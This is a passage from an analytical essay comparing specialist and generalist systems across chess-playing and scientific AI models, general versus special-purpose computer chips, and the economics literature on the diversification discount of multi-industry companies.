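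Queen then practiced for seven rounds. In each round, it explained a position and the positions that would follow its three most promising moves. Another language model merged these explanations, and Queen trained on the merged version unless Stockfish showed that it recommended a worse move. This brought Queen's rating to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's.

Queen still plays 290 points below the network inside it. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of putting the network's knowledge into words. They kept the network frozen while the language model learned to read it, so learning to write about chess did not reduce the network's chess skill. Queen also did not simply copy the network, since it chose a different move from Leela 54% of the time in positions with at least five good moves.

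Language models' weakness at chess doesn't seem to come from their design. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) trained a model from Llama, a family of general language models, to play chess. The model reached an estimated rating of 2630, although on a different scale from Queen's.

### AlphaZero's separate networks

AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, is somewhere between a specialist and a generalist. It started with only the rules of a game, played against itself, and trained a network to predict good moves and likely winners. The network then guided a search, which produced better games to learn from. The same method mastered chess, shogi and Go, and in chess it surpassed the strongest engines that scored positions with handwritten rules.

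AlphaZero's learning method was general, but DeepMind used it to train a new network from scratch for each game, so each resulting player was a specialist. AlphaZero's success therefore doesn't show whether one network could play chess, shogi and Go equally well.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a single language model on chess, a chess variant with shuffled starting positions, Connect Four and Hex. With search, the model played chess at grandmaster level, so training one network on several board games doesn't rule out strong play.

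AlphaZero also helped the specialists. Leela uses its method, and Stockfish now learns from Leela's scores.

### What AlphaFold builds in

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts that shape. Goldfeder and colleagues call it the archetypal case for specialisation because its design and training were specific to the task.

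AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, begins by finding related proteins in other species and lining up their sequences. If the 75th amino acid tends to change whenever the 20th does, the two probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other. The program records its evidence about every pair of amino acids and checks it for consistency in groups of three. If one amino acid is close to a second and the second is close to a third, the first and third can't be far apart. A final stage places the amino acids in space in a way that doesn't depend on how the whole protein is turned. The program learned from structures that laboratories had solved by experiment over decades.

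AlphaFold's design was a great success, but it doesn't show how breadth affects performance, because the programs it beat at predicting protein structures were also specialists. To measure that effect, researchers would have to train a general model on the same structures and alignments, then compare it with AlphaFold.

Within biology, a broader scope has helped. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. On several of these tasks, it was more accurate than dedicated programs. It relies less than AlphaFold 2 on alignments of related protein sequences and has fewer built-in geometric rules. As in chess, the developers removed some domain knowledge and kept the system within one field, but they also widened the range of molecules it covers.

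An ordinary language model is poorly suited to predicting a protein's structure on its own, because it would have to write out the coordinates of thousands of atoms, accurate to around a ten-millionth of a millimetre. It can instead look up one of the more than 200 million predictions in AlphaFold's public database, or run AlphaFold on a new sequence.

### A broader model for weather

Microsoft's Aurora (2025) is a 1.3-billion-parameter foundation model for the atmosphere and oceans. Its developers pretrained it on more than a million hours of data from forecasts, climate simulations and reconstructions of past weather. They then finetuned it separately to predict high-resolution weather, air pollution, ocean waves and tropical cyclone tracks.

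Aurora outperformed the established forecasting systems on most measures in all four areas, using a small fraction of the computation. Most of those systems simulate physics, so the result mainly shows the strength of neural networks. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind network trained only for global weather, is a more useful comparison for judging breadth. Aurora beat GraphCast on most measures too, but had about 35 times as many parameters. Pretraining Aurora on more kinds of data also improved its forecasts, which is better evidence that breadth itself helped.

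Aurora can't discuss law or play chess, so it is a generalist only within Earth science. It is still broader than the specialists it beat, and much of what it learns about wind and pressure helps it predict waves and pollution.

### What keeps a specialist ahead

The Llama model's success suggests that chess training matters more than the form of the data. A chess position fits on a single line of text, so the common explanation that a specialist leads because its data isn't text is weaker for chess than for proteins and weather, where it is plausible.

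An exact objective may also explain the specialist's advantage, but it helps developers train general models too, as it did in mathematics and programming. A chess game has a definite result, and a laboratory can check a predicted protein structure.

Chess engines gain little from training on other subjects because they can generate as many games as their developers can afford to run. By contrast, experimental biologists had solved fewer than 200,000 protein structures when AlphaFold 2 was trained, and weather forecasters have only one atmosphere to observe. In both fields, training on related problems improved the models. Similarly, languages with little text gained the most from sharing a model with other languages.

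Programs can also generate endless practice in mathematics and code, yet general models now do very well there. This may be because developers include that practice when training frontier models, since customers pay for the skills. Few people need a chatbot to play grandmaster chess, and Epoch AI describes the game's broader significance as low. Some of the gap between Gemini and Leela probably comes from limited chess training, and more training could close that part of the gap.

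Stockfish's speed would be harder for a general model to match. On the best hardware, Stockfish searches 5 million positions in the time a model writing 100 tokens a second takes to produce one token. More training could improve the model's judgement of each position, but it would still search far fewer of them. The obvious remedy is to let the model run a search program.

### General models that call specialists

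A general language model with access to the chess engine Stockfish can send it a position and play the move it returns. The combined system then plays as well as Stockfish, even if the language model alone would lose to a good amateur.

A medical example is less trivial because the general model has to combine several findings. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paired GPT-4o with two small specialist models, one for reports of heart ultrasounds and one for images of the heart's electrical activity. The system predicted whether a patient would be admitted to hospital, why, and how severe the case would be. The table gives the average AUROC for the three tasks, where 0.5 is about what guessing would score.

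| System | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.671 |
| With the electrical specialist | 0.734 |
| With the ultrasound specialist | 0.752 |
| With both | 0.798 |

The ultrasound specialist helped more, even though it reads text, which is further evidence that specialists can help with text as well as other kinds of data. Replacing GPT-4o with each of five other general models, while keeping both specialists, gave scores from 0.764 to 0.791, so the specialists mattered more than the choice among these general models. But all six general models are now old, and a frontier model might need less help. The main test also covered only 613 cases, mostly or entirely from one hospital.

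When a general model calls a tool for chess or cardiology, the skill stays in a separate program. This doesn't show that one network can learn either subject without losing skill elsewhere, and the tradeoff inside the general model could be as severe as ever. The approach fits Goldfeder and colleagues' recommendation to build the strongest specialists and combine them where needed.

But the results weaken their argument from finite resources. Wang's two specialists have 56 million parameters in total. A thousand specialists of that average size would have 28 billion, which would make a general model with 100 billion parameters only about a quarter larger. Only the relevant specialists would have to run for each patient. If specialists are this small, a system can add many skills without greatly reducing the capacity available for each.

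The general model still needs enough skill to choose the right tool and judge its answers. Wang and colleagues' system weighted each specialist's finding based on the specialist's confidence and how far it disagreed with the other specialist. This improved AUROC by about 2% compared with equal weighting. The system sent the 18.6% of cases with too much uncertainty to a clinician.

A system can also get the right answer from a specialist and explain it badly. On a scale from 1 to 5, Queen scored 2.76 for its use of chess ideas and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61, though Sol was also the judge. A student who wanted to understand the game might therefore learn more from Sol, even though it is the weaker player.

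Tools help a general model only in fields where someone has already built a good one, and they are often available to everyone. The chess engine Stockfish is free, so a general model that uses it gains no advantage over a human who does the same.

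## General-purpose and special-purpose chips

On a fixed budget, most of the generalist AI models compared so far perform at most a few percentage points worse than specialists. General-purpose computer chips, however, can need several hundred times as much energy as special-purpose chips for the same job, yet they dominated computing for decades.

### Where a general processor's energy goes

A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in a laptop or server, can run any program because it follows a list of instructions. To add two numbers, it fetches the next instruction, decodes it, reads the numbers from a small store, sends them to an adder and writes the result back. Every step uses energy, although only the adder does the calculation.

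In *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011) measured the energy overhead of using general-purpose processors to compress high-definition video. They compared a baseline of four such processors working together with an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip wired for one job. The processors used about 140 picojoules per instruction, while the simple additions and subtractions in video compression need only a few tenths of a picojoule each. Overall, they used 500 times as much energy per frame as the ASIC.

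No single overhead accounts for the 500-fold gap in energy efficiency. Eliminating the energy spent on fetching and decoding instructions would have improved efficiency by less than a third. Eliminating all energy use except that of the arithmetic units would have improved it only about 20-fold.

The researchers then converted the general design in stages.

| Design | Energy per frame, compared with the ASIC |
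|---|---|
| Four general processors | 500 times |
| With units that do many similar operations at once | 50 times |
| With instructions designed for video compression | 3 times |

The units added in the first stage resemble those in ordinary PC chips and are useful for many programs. With them, one instruction could do up to 18 operations, but about 90% of the energy still went to overhead.

The next stage added much more specialised instructions. To compress video, a program looks for where each block of the picture was in an earlier frame, so that it can store the block's movement instead of all its pixels. It compares the block with many possible positions, pixel by pixel. Hameed and colleagues built a unit that compares all 256 pixels of a block at once and can shift the picture by one pixel in a single step for the next comparison. One instruction does hundreds of operations, so its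 overhead hardly matters. The finished design matched the ASIC's speed in a similar area of silicon.

This design was a general processor with two or three special units for each part of the job. It removed most of the inefficiency that comes with generality and could still run any program. But the special units don't help run a spreadsheet, and a chip that supported a thousand jobs this way would need thousands of them.

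The 500-fold gap is also close to a worst case. Arithmetic with decimal fractions takes about ten times as much energy as the small whole-number operations in video compression, so the overhead matters less in programs that use such arithmetic. If a program spends most of its energy moving data to and from memory, an ASIC has little advantage.

### Google's first Tensor Processing Unit

Google began considering special chips for its data centres in 2006, but at first the few programs that could use them ran on spare capacity at almost no cost. In 2013 the company calculated that it would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It then designed and installed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running neural networks, in 15 months.

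Neural networks consist largely of multiplications and additions, and the TPU has 65,536 small units that do both. It leaves out most of the circuitry that a CPU uses to predict what a program will need next. Its control circuits take up 2% of the chip's area.

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compared Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) with an Intel CPU and an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) of the same period. GPUs were originally designed to draw images, which they do by carrying out many calculations in parallel. On average across six programs, weighted by how much Google used each, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. Per watt used by the whole server, it did 17 to 34 times as much work as the CPU and 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU.

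The TPU's advantage varied widely around those averages. It ran one image-recognition network 71 times as fast as the CPU, but one language network only 1.2 times as fast, because it spent 62% of its time on the language network waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that faster memory would roughly triple the TPU's average speed, so even this specialized chip was much slower than its designers could have made it.

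Part of the TPU's advantage came from Google's requirement that one of its programs respond within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the GPU had to work in small batches, at 37% of its maximum rate, while the TPU could run at 80% of its own.

The TPU specialises in a kind of arithmetic but serves many tasks. Google used the same chip to rank search results, translate text, recognise images and run AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at Go. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in June 2017, the month Google presented the TPU results. A chip wired only for the older language networks would have been a poor investment, but later TPUs could run transformers using the same basic approach.

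### Why general chips dominated

Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, attribute the success of general-purpose chips to their sales. Customers in every industry bought CPUs, and the revenue paid for better ones, which attracted more customers. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and new factories over a decade. By one estimate, processors became about 400,000 times faster after 1971. Makers of specialised chips had to recover their design costs from fewer sales.

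A special-purpose chip could be far better than general-purpose chips when it goes on sale and still be a bad purchase if they catch up quickly. Suppose it is ten times as fast. If general-purpose chips double in speed every two years, they catch up in about 6.6 years, because a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. If they improve by only 5% a year, catching up takes about 47 years.

| Special chip's initial advantage | General chips double every two years | General chips improve 5% a year |
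|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 years | 14 years |
| 10 times | 6.6 years | 47 years |
| 100 times | 13 years | 94 years |

The example assumes that nobody updates the special-purpose chip. A new version made with the latest manufacturing process could restore its lead, but the maker would have to pay for another design.

Lisp machines were special-purpose computers that lost out to general-purpose ones. They were built to run Lisp, a programming language that AI researchers favoured in the 1970s and 1980s. In Lisp, the type of a piece of data, such as a number or a list, often isn't known until the program runs, so an ordinary computer has to run extra instructions to check it. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed computers that attached a type label to each piece of data and checked the label while doing the arithmetic. Companies such as Symbolics sold these machines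 for tens of thousands of dollars.

By the late 1980s, cheaper general-purpose workstations ran Lisp well enough, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Better Lisp software for ordinary computers and falling demand for AI programs also contributed. Symbolics, which made Lisp machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1993. Its customers had little reason to pay for a specialized machine whose advantage might disappear within a few years, especially when an ordinary workstation could also run their other software.

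### When a special chip pays off

Whether a special-purpose chip pays off depends on how much work its owner has for it, as well as how long its advantage lasts. Suppose the chip costs $50 million to design and does a task for 10 cents that costs $1 on a general-purpose chip. It saves 90 cents per task, so it recovers its design cost after about 56 million tasks.

At 20 million tasks a year, the special chip would recover its design cost in 2.8 years if general chips didn't improve. But if the cost of a task on general chips halves every two years, the saving on each task keeps shrinking. After 6.6 years, the general chip also does the task for 10 cents, and the special chip has saved only about $39 million in total, so it never recovers its design cost. If general chips improve by 5% a year, the special chip recovers that cost in about three years.

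Thompson and Spanuth did this calculation in more detail. They estimated how many specialised chips a buyer would need to justify the design cost if CPUs improved as fast as they did in the peak years of progress, and how many if CPUs improved at the slower rate of 2008 to 2013.

| Special chip's speed advantage | CPUs improve 48% a year | CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
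| 2 times | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

In the comparison, specialised chips could also use the newest manufacturing process, so the difference doesn't come from assuming that they never improve. When CPUs improve slowly, a specialised chip is worth keeping for longer before a cheap CPU makes it obsolete, so it has more time to earn back its share of the design cost.

Bitcoin mining is an extreme case in which special-purpose chips replaced general-purpose ones. To add a batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and collect a reward, a miner has to find a number that, when combined with the batch and put through a fixed formula, gives a sufficiently small result. The only practical method is to try one number after another. Miners began with CPUs, then moved to GPUs from 2010 and to ASICs from 2013. A good graphics card of 2011 made several hundred million attempts a second.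 Bitmain's Antminer S21, which was announced in 2023 and is full of mining ASICs, makes about 200 trillion. It draws perhaps a dozen times as much power as the card, so it makes tens of thousands of times as many attempts per unit of energy, though better manufacturing accounts for part of the improvement.

Thompson and Spanuth write that a calculation suits a special-purpose chip when it splits into many parts that can run at once, follows a stable pattern, needs little data from memory and tolerates low precision. Bitcoin mining has nearly all of these features, because the attempts are independent, the formula stays the same and the calculation needs almost no memory.

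Competition also makes it hard for a general-purpose chip to be good enough for Bitcoin mining. Bitcoin automatically makes the puzzle harder as miners add machines, so rewards arrive at about the same rate. A miner with a general-purpose chip shares this fixed pool of rewards with owners of ASICs, and would spend far more on electricity than the chip could earn. A Lisp programmer, by contrast, could still finish the job on an ordinary workstation that was half as fast as a Lisp machine.

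### How slower progress splits computing

For decades, engineers could make a chip's transistors smaller and faster without increasing the power used per unit of area. That ended around 2005, and further shrinking became more expensive. Thompson and Spanuth argue that the cycle in which better CPUs led to more sales, and those sales paid for better CPUs, then began to reverse. Customers had less reason to replace their computers, so there was less revenue to pay for the next improvement. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing PCs every five to six years instead of every four.

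The cost of developing and building a leading chip factory rose by 13% a year, while the market grew by 5%. The number of companies with such a factory fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four in 2014–2016.

Heavy users whose calculations suit specialised chips then have a reason to switch to them, which removes more of the revenue that paid for CPU improvements. Thompson and Spanuth expected computing to split into a fast lane of users with specialised chips and a slow lane of users who remain on CPUs. The slow lane would include databases, whose calculations suit specialised chips badly, scientists who do unusual calculations on a small scale, and thousands of small users who could jointly justify a specialised chip but would find it too hard to organise the purchase.

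Their prediction about who would move away from CPUs has held up well. In the three months to October 2026, Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products, 110% more than a year earlier. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Who owns the world's compute?* that Google holds about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that TPUs provide around three quarters of Google's share. That would make Google's TPUs nearly a fifth of the total. The other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia's GPUs.

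These shares are approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by the maximum number of 8-bit operations they can do, but real performance can differ. A chip with slow memory may spend much of its time waiting for data, as the first TPU did.

Amazon is also selling more chips of its own design. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026) says Amazon's custom-chip revenue is running at $25 billion a year and that the company plans to offer Trainium, its AI chip, to customers outside its own cloud. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports demand for TPUs from nearly 100 customers. Both companies still use many Nvidia GPUs.

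### Objections to the account of decline

Computing has not split into as many narrow parts as Thompson and Spanuth expected. They count a GPU as a specialised chip, which is fair compared with a CPU. A GPU runs at about a third of a CPU's clock speed but does roughly 100 times as many calculations in each cycle, so it handles parallel work very well but other work poorly. But Nvidia's GPUs are generalists compared with a cryptocurrency-mining chip, because they can run weather simulations, graphics and almost every kind of neural network.

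The sales cycle that once favoured CPUs seems to have started again around GPUs. Nvidia's sales pay for new designs, and customers switch to them quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, one new model, the B300, came to account for most of the AI computing power that Nvidia sold. So CPUs lost ground to GPUs, another broad but somewhat narrower platform, rather than to hundreds of chips for separate tasks.

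Users can also change their calculations to suit an existing chip. AI researchers did this when they rewrote their programs for GPUs, which gave them much of the benefit of special hardware without the cost of designing it. Thompson and Spanuth acknowledge this option and add that cloud companies can finance a chip and rent it to customers who are each too small to justify their own. Google's TPUs have nearly 100 customers, which suggests that this works. Renting should leave fewer users dependent on slowly improving general-purpose chips, though it can't help those whose calculations don't suit specialized hardware.

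Shared factories weaken the prediction that separate kinds of chip will stop benefiting each other. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both Nvidia's GPUs and AMD's CPUs, so money spent on AI chips helps to pay for manufacturing processes that TSMC can later use to make CPUs. Manufacturing also progressed faster than in one forecast that Thompson and Spanuth cited, which predicted that chips of the "5-nanometre" generation would reach large-scale production by 2026. Apple was already selling phones that contained them in 2020.

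A different objection is that specialisation can't replace progress in manufacturing for long. *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), by Fuchs and Wentzlaff, argues that specialised chips owe much of their improvement to better transistors, and that the returns from specialising diminish when transistors stop improving. For example, once the designers of Hameed's video chip had cut its gap with the ASIC from 500 times to 3, further specialisation of the same kind could save at most another factor of about 3. A user who moves to specialised hardware gets one large improvement, but later gains may be as slow as those on general-purpose chips.

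I put more weight on the sales evidence than on the forecasts. CPUs are no longer central to the fastest-growing part of computing, as Thompson and Spanuth predicted, but the chip that has gained the most does many jobs.

### Lessons for AI models

Sutton's bitter lesson also rests on the falling cost of computing. Sara Hooker drew a different lesson in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware, not because they are better. She adds that chips designed for today's neural networks make it more expensive to try anything else. If so, the success of large general models depended partly on which chips were available, and is weaker evidence of what other designs could have achieved.

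Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has argued from the history of technology that no single AI model will win. "There is not one tool to rule the world," he told investors in October 2026, according to Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*. His example was software for building neural networks, where Google's TensorFlow looked dominant until PyTorch overtook it. Amazon sells access to many companies' models, so it would benefit if Jassy were right. He expects six to eight models that can each handle at least 95% of the work, which would make them all generalists, so he isn't really predicting that specialists will win.

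The catch-up calculation applies more directly to AI models. When frontier models are improving quickly, a company that spends $50 million on a specialised model may have only a year or two to earn the money back. If progress slowed, the investment would become more attractive, as special-purpose chips did when CPUs began improving more slowly.

But a model can be retrained, while a chip's circuits are fixed when it leaves the factory. Google's 15 months was fast for a new chip, but a developer can finetune an existing model in days and copy the result at almost no cost. This makes specialising cheaper, because a specialist's developer can start again from each new general model. Breadth is cheaper too, because a general model's developer can add a skill through more training, while a chip's designer has to give up silicon permanently to a new unit.

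Generality also has a different drawback in chips than it may have in models. A CPU gets the same answer as an ASIC running the same calculation, but it takes longer and uses more energy. A model that learns too many tasks for its size may give worse answers, and waiting longer won't necessarily fix them. The 500-fold gap is therefore a reason for concern about running costs, where small specialised models also have an advantage, but it doesn't show that a broad model must be less accurate.

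## Diversified companies and their market value

A diversified company operates in several industries, which makes it a generalist among firms. Researchers can't bench-test a company as they would a computer chip, but they can use the price investors put on it every trading day. If breadth makes a company worse at each of its businesses, investors should pay less for it than for a matched set of single-industry companies in the same industries. Economists call this gap the diversification discount and have argued for thirty years about whether it exists and what causes it.

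### How economists measure the discount

American companies report sales separately for each large line of business, called a segment. A segment has no market price because investors can buy shares only in the whole company, so economists estimate what it would be worth alone. They take the median ratio of market value (shares plus debt) to sales among companies that operate only in the segment's industry, and multiply that ratio by the segment's sales.

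Suppose a company sells $100 million of medical devices and $200 million of groceries a year.

| Segment | Sales ($ million) | Value-to-sales ratio of single-industry companies | Implied value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 100 | 1.5 | 150 |
| Groceries | 200 | 0.8 | 160 |
| Whole company | 300 | | 310 |

If investors value the whole company at $270 million, the discount is 13%.

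Lang and Stulz (1994), in *Tobin's q, Corporate Diversification, and Firm Performance*, used a different ratio, Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. They found that diversified American companies had a lower q than comparable sets of single-industry companies throughout the 1980s. Berger and Ofek (1995), in *Diversifications Effect on Firm Value*, used the method in the table, among others, and estimated an average loss of 13 to 15% between 1986 and 1991. The loss was smaller when a company's segments belonged to the same broad industry. By such methods, the diversified companies that traded at a discount in 1995 had lost over $800 billion in total, according to Graham, Lemmon and Wolf (1998), in *Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?*

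A discount doesn't prove that shareholders would gain if the company split up, or that it would be worth more today if it had never diversified. Much of the later research is about that second claim.

### Why breadth could lower or raise a company's value

The best-studied cost of diversification is that companies subsidize their weak divisions. Suppose a company has $100 million to invest, and new investment earns 15% a year in one division and 5% in another. Putting everything into the stronger division earns $15 million a year, while an even split earns $10 million. Head office may split the money anyway, out of a sense of fairness or to keep a failing business alive. Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000), in *The Cost of Diversity*, found that diversified American companies misallocated investment between 1979 and 1993. They misallocated more when their divisions' opportunities differed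 more, and the discount in their market value grew with both the misallocation and the differences in opportunity.

Managers may also diversify for their own benefit. A larger company can bring them higher pay and more prestige. Diversification also protects them if one industry does badly, since their careers depend on a single employer. Senior managers have limited attention, so a new division may take time that the old ones needed.

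Diversification also has advantages. Divisions can share factories, brands and distribution. The company can move money and equipment from a shrinking industry to a growing one, and head office may judge a division's prospects better than a bank could. Losses in one division can also reduce the tax on another's profits. Berger and Ofek found that this tax saving offset a modest part of the discount.

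Hodrick, who teaches corporate finance, points out that shareholders can spread their risk themselves by buying shares in several companies. This weakens the case for a company diversifying to lower risk. But lenders may benefit. If two divisions rarely do badly at the same time, the company is less likely to default, so it can borrow more.

*Two Puzzles about the Diversification Discount (2003)* found that companies with several divisions in one narrow industry also traded at a large discount. The subsidy explanation doesn't fit this finding, because these divisions should have similar investment opportunities. Either having several divisions lowers a company's value even when they are all in one industry, or the discount is measured incorrectly.

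### Companies that were cheap before they diversified

A company whose main market is shrinking has more reason to enter a new one, so companies that diversify may already be doing badly. Lang and Stulz found that companies that diversified had performed poorly beforehand, although the evidence that their Tobin's q was below their industry's average was weak.

Campa and Kedia (2002), in *Explaining the Diversification Discount*, corrected in three ways for the fact that companies choose whether to diversify. The simplest compares each company with itself over time. If a company traded 10% below its benchmark before it entered a second industry and 12% below afterwards, diversification can account for at most 2 percentage points of the discount, provided nothing else changed. The other two model the decision to diversify, using facts that should affect that decision but not the company's value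 directly. The discount shrank under every correction and sometimes became a premium.

Such facts are hard to find. Membership of a major stock index, for example, might make it easier for a company to buy others, but it might also raise its share price. The results can depend heavily on which one economists choose. *Global diversification discount and its discontents* (Chang, Kogut and Yang, 2016) replicated a study of companies that had expanded abroad. It used the same specifications except for the variable that corrects for selection, and its results contradicted those of the original study.

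Graham and colleagues looked instead at the companies that firms bought. In their example, an acquirer pays the market price for a company that is already cheap for its industry.

| | Sales | Market value | Value implied by its industry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquirer | 100 | 115 | 115 | 0% |
| Target | 65 | 70 | 81 | −14% |
| Combined company | 165 | 185 | 196 | −6% |

After the merger, the combined company is worth exactly what its two parts were worth, but the standard method shows a new discount of 6%.

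In a draft from July 2000, Graham and colleagues reported much the same pattern in 286 real acquisitions. The acquirers' value fell by about 6% relative to their benchmarks over two years, and the targets had traded about 9% below theirs in their last year of independence. Most of the acquirers' fall came from adding these cheap targets. In a second sample, of single-segment companies that added segments, the average discount grew from about zero to 13%, and cheap acquisitions explained about half of it. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the other half could be a real cost of diversification.

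Share prices tend to rise when a company sells divisions to concentrate on its main business, which defenders of the discount can also cite as evidence. But companies choose when to sell divisions, and Campa and Kedia found signs of selection in those decisions too. A company is most likely to sell a division that it runs badly, so the gain is weak evidence about the divisions that companies keep.

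A larger sample has since weakened the argument from selection. Belén Villalonga (2004) matched 150 companies that diversified with similar ones that didn't, and found no significant loss of value. Hund, Monk and Tice (2024), in *The Berger–Ofek Diversification Discount Is Just Poor Firm Matching*, repeated the test with 672 diversifying companies from 1977 to 2016 and found that measured value fell by about 10% after diversification, even with the matching. They think the measure itself is faulty, so they don't conclude that diversification destroys value.

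If the original selection argument is right, economists should expect even well-run diversified companies to trade at a discount. In Gomes and Livdan's model, companies diversify only when doing so is best for their shareholders. The model still produces a discount, because companies enter new industries when they have few good opportunities left in their old one.

### Counting workplaces instead of segments

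Companies decide how to divide their business into segments, and they had to report only those that made up at least a tenth of sales, assets or profits. Villalonga (2004), in *Diversification Discount or Premium?*, compared these reports with a US Census database that covers workplaces in nearly every private industry. She grouped each company's workplaces by industry into business units, then calculated the discount for the same companies using the reported segments and again using these units. The sample had 12,708 company-years, where a company observed for five years counts five times.

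| | Company reports | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of segments or business units | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| Share of companies counted as diversified | 36% | 79% |
| Average difference in q, adjusted for industry | −0.18 | +0.28 |

The discount became a premium. For a company with $1 billion of assets, a difference of 0.28 in q is worth $280 million.

Villalonga offers two explanations and thinks both contribute. The first is that a segment often combines related activities, so company reports mostly reveal diversification into unrelated industries. Investors may pay less for unrelated diversification and more for related diversification, which only the census data capture. The second is that companies group their activities to hide the most profitable ones from competitors, which makes their segments look worse than they are.

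The premium is less secure than the table suggests. Before the adjustment for industry, companies with a single business unit had an average q of 2.6, and the others had 1.6. So the premium comes entirely from the adjustment, which relied on rather few companies. Only a fifth of the sample had a single business unit, and a third of the industry averages came from the broadest grouping, such as all manufacturers of a general type. When Villalonga excluded companies that depended on those averages, the premium fell to 0.18. The census and the company reports also disagreed about the broad sector of 24% of companies that had only one business in either source, although these should be simple to classify.

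Acquisitions can also distort Tobin's q. Suppose a company's books list assets of $50 million, and investors value it at $80 million, so its q is 1.6. If a buyer pays $80 million for the company, its books may record the purchase at that price. The acquired business then has a q of 1, although nothing about it has changed. Cláudia Custódio argued in 2014 that this accounting rule could explain much of the discount.

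### Old, large companies compared with young, small ones

Hund and colleagues make the most damaging criticism of the standard method. Investors pay less per dollar of sales for large, old companies than for small, young ones, probably because the young ones have more room to grow. Diversified companies tend to be large and old. On average, those in the study had about 15 times the sales of the single-industry companies used as their benchmark and were about 3.5 times as old.

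This mismatch alone can produce a discount. American companies with sales of about $400 million were worth 1.60 times their sales, while those with $200 million were worth 1.78 times. A company with two equal segments and $400 million of sales would therefore seem to be worth about 10% less than two typical companies half its size, even if diversification had no effect on value.

Hund and colleagues tested this by replacing each diversified company with a single-industry company of similar sales, then comparing the replacement with the same set of smaller companies. The single-industry replacements had a discount of 10.6%, compared with 15.2% for the diversified companies. The gap came mainly from small companies, and it was not statistically significant among companies with sales above $250 million.

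They also scrambled the industries, so a segment might be compared with companies in a different business. The discount stayed at around 11%, which suggests that it had little to do with industry.

A new method sorts companies each year into a grid by sales and age, and compares each diversified company with the median single-industry company in the same cell. Across 102,497 company-years, the standard method gave diversified companies a discount of about 11%, while the new method gave them a premium of about 7%. The premium was no longer statistically significant after controlling for other features of the companies.

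This method ignores industry, so a company that is half retailer and half software firm might be compared with a large supermarket chain. Hund and colleagues accept that this inflates the premium. When they matched companies by broad industry, the premium was 4% for companies whose segments all belonged to one broad industry and 10% for the rest. To decide which comparison was better, they tested which group's daily share price movements were most like those of the diversified companies. Companies of similar size and age received about two thirds of the weight and industry peers one third. Combining the two measures with these weights left no discount. But neither group was a close match, since each on its own explained less than a tenth of the daily movements.

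More fundamentally, researchers disagree about what a diversified company should be compared with. If it split up, it would become several smaller companies, not one large single-industry company. The standard method is at least meant to estimate what the parts would be worth, but it wrongly assumes that a forty-year-old grocery division would be priced like a typical young grocer if it became independent. On balance, the evidence suggests that diversification reduces the average American company's market value by little or nothing, and that the original estimate of 13 to 15% was far too high.

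### Productivity inside factories

Economists can use census data on factories to measure productivity instead of relying on share prices. Productivity is how much a factory produces from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. *Effects of Corporate Diversification on Productivity* (Schoar, 2002) found that diversified companies were more productive than single-industry ones at any given time. But when a company diversified, its overall productivity fell, because the factories it already owned became less productive even though the ones it acquired improved.

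Schoar called this the "new toy" effect, because managers seem to turn their attention to the new business and neglect the old one. It is the closest thing in this research to a tradeoff between tasks, since the company has a fixed supply of good management and giving more of it to one factory leaves less for the others.

If diversified companies are more productive, it is odd that investors value them less. Investors' lack of information doesn't seem to be the reason, because share prices followed productivity as closely in diversified companies as in others. Schoar found some evidence that diversified companies paid higher wages, so part of the gain may have gone to workers instead of shareholders.

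She also found a discount when she used factory data to divide companies into business units, though it was smaller than the one based on company reports. Villalonga replied that the factory data leave out shops, banks, transport and other services, and that fewer than a fifth of companies with several segments are purely manufacturers. When she limited her own sample to manufacturers, the premium fell almost to zero, at 0.03. Diversification may therefore be less useful in manufacturing than elsewhere.

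Vojislav Maksimovic and Gordon Phillips also used factory data but reached a less favourable result in 2002. They found that diversified companies were less productive than single-industry companies of similar size, except among the smallest firms. Yet most diversified companies expanded their divisions much as a profit-maximising owner would, putting more into a division when it was productive and demand in its industry was growing. Maksimovic and Phillips suggest that a company that is very good at one industry does best to grow there, while one that is moderately good at several does best to diversify. If so, forcing diversified companies to specialise would not make them as productive as the existing specialists.

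### Emerging markets and financial crises

Diversification should be more useful where outside finance is scarce or hard to trust. Tarun Khanna and Krishna Palepu studied this in India, where families often control groups of legally separate companies in many industries. In the 1990s, a new Indian company could struggle to find investors, experienced managers or courts that enforced contracts quickly. A large group could provide its own money and managers, and customers already knew its name. Khanna and Palepu found that companies in moderately diversified groups did worse than those in less diversified groups, but companies in the most diversified groups outperformed independent companies. A group may need to be very broad before it can replace these missing institutions.

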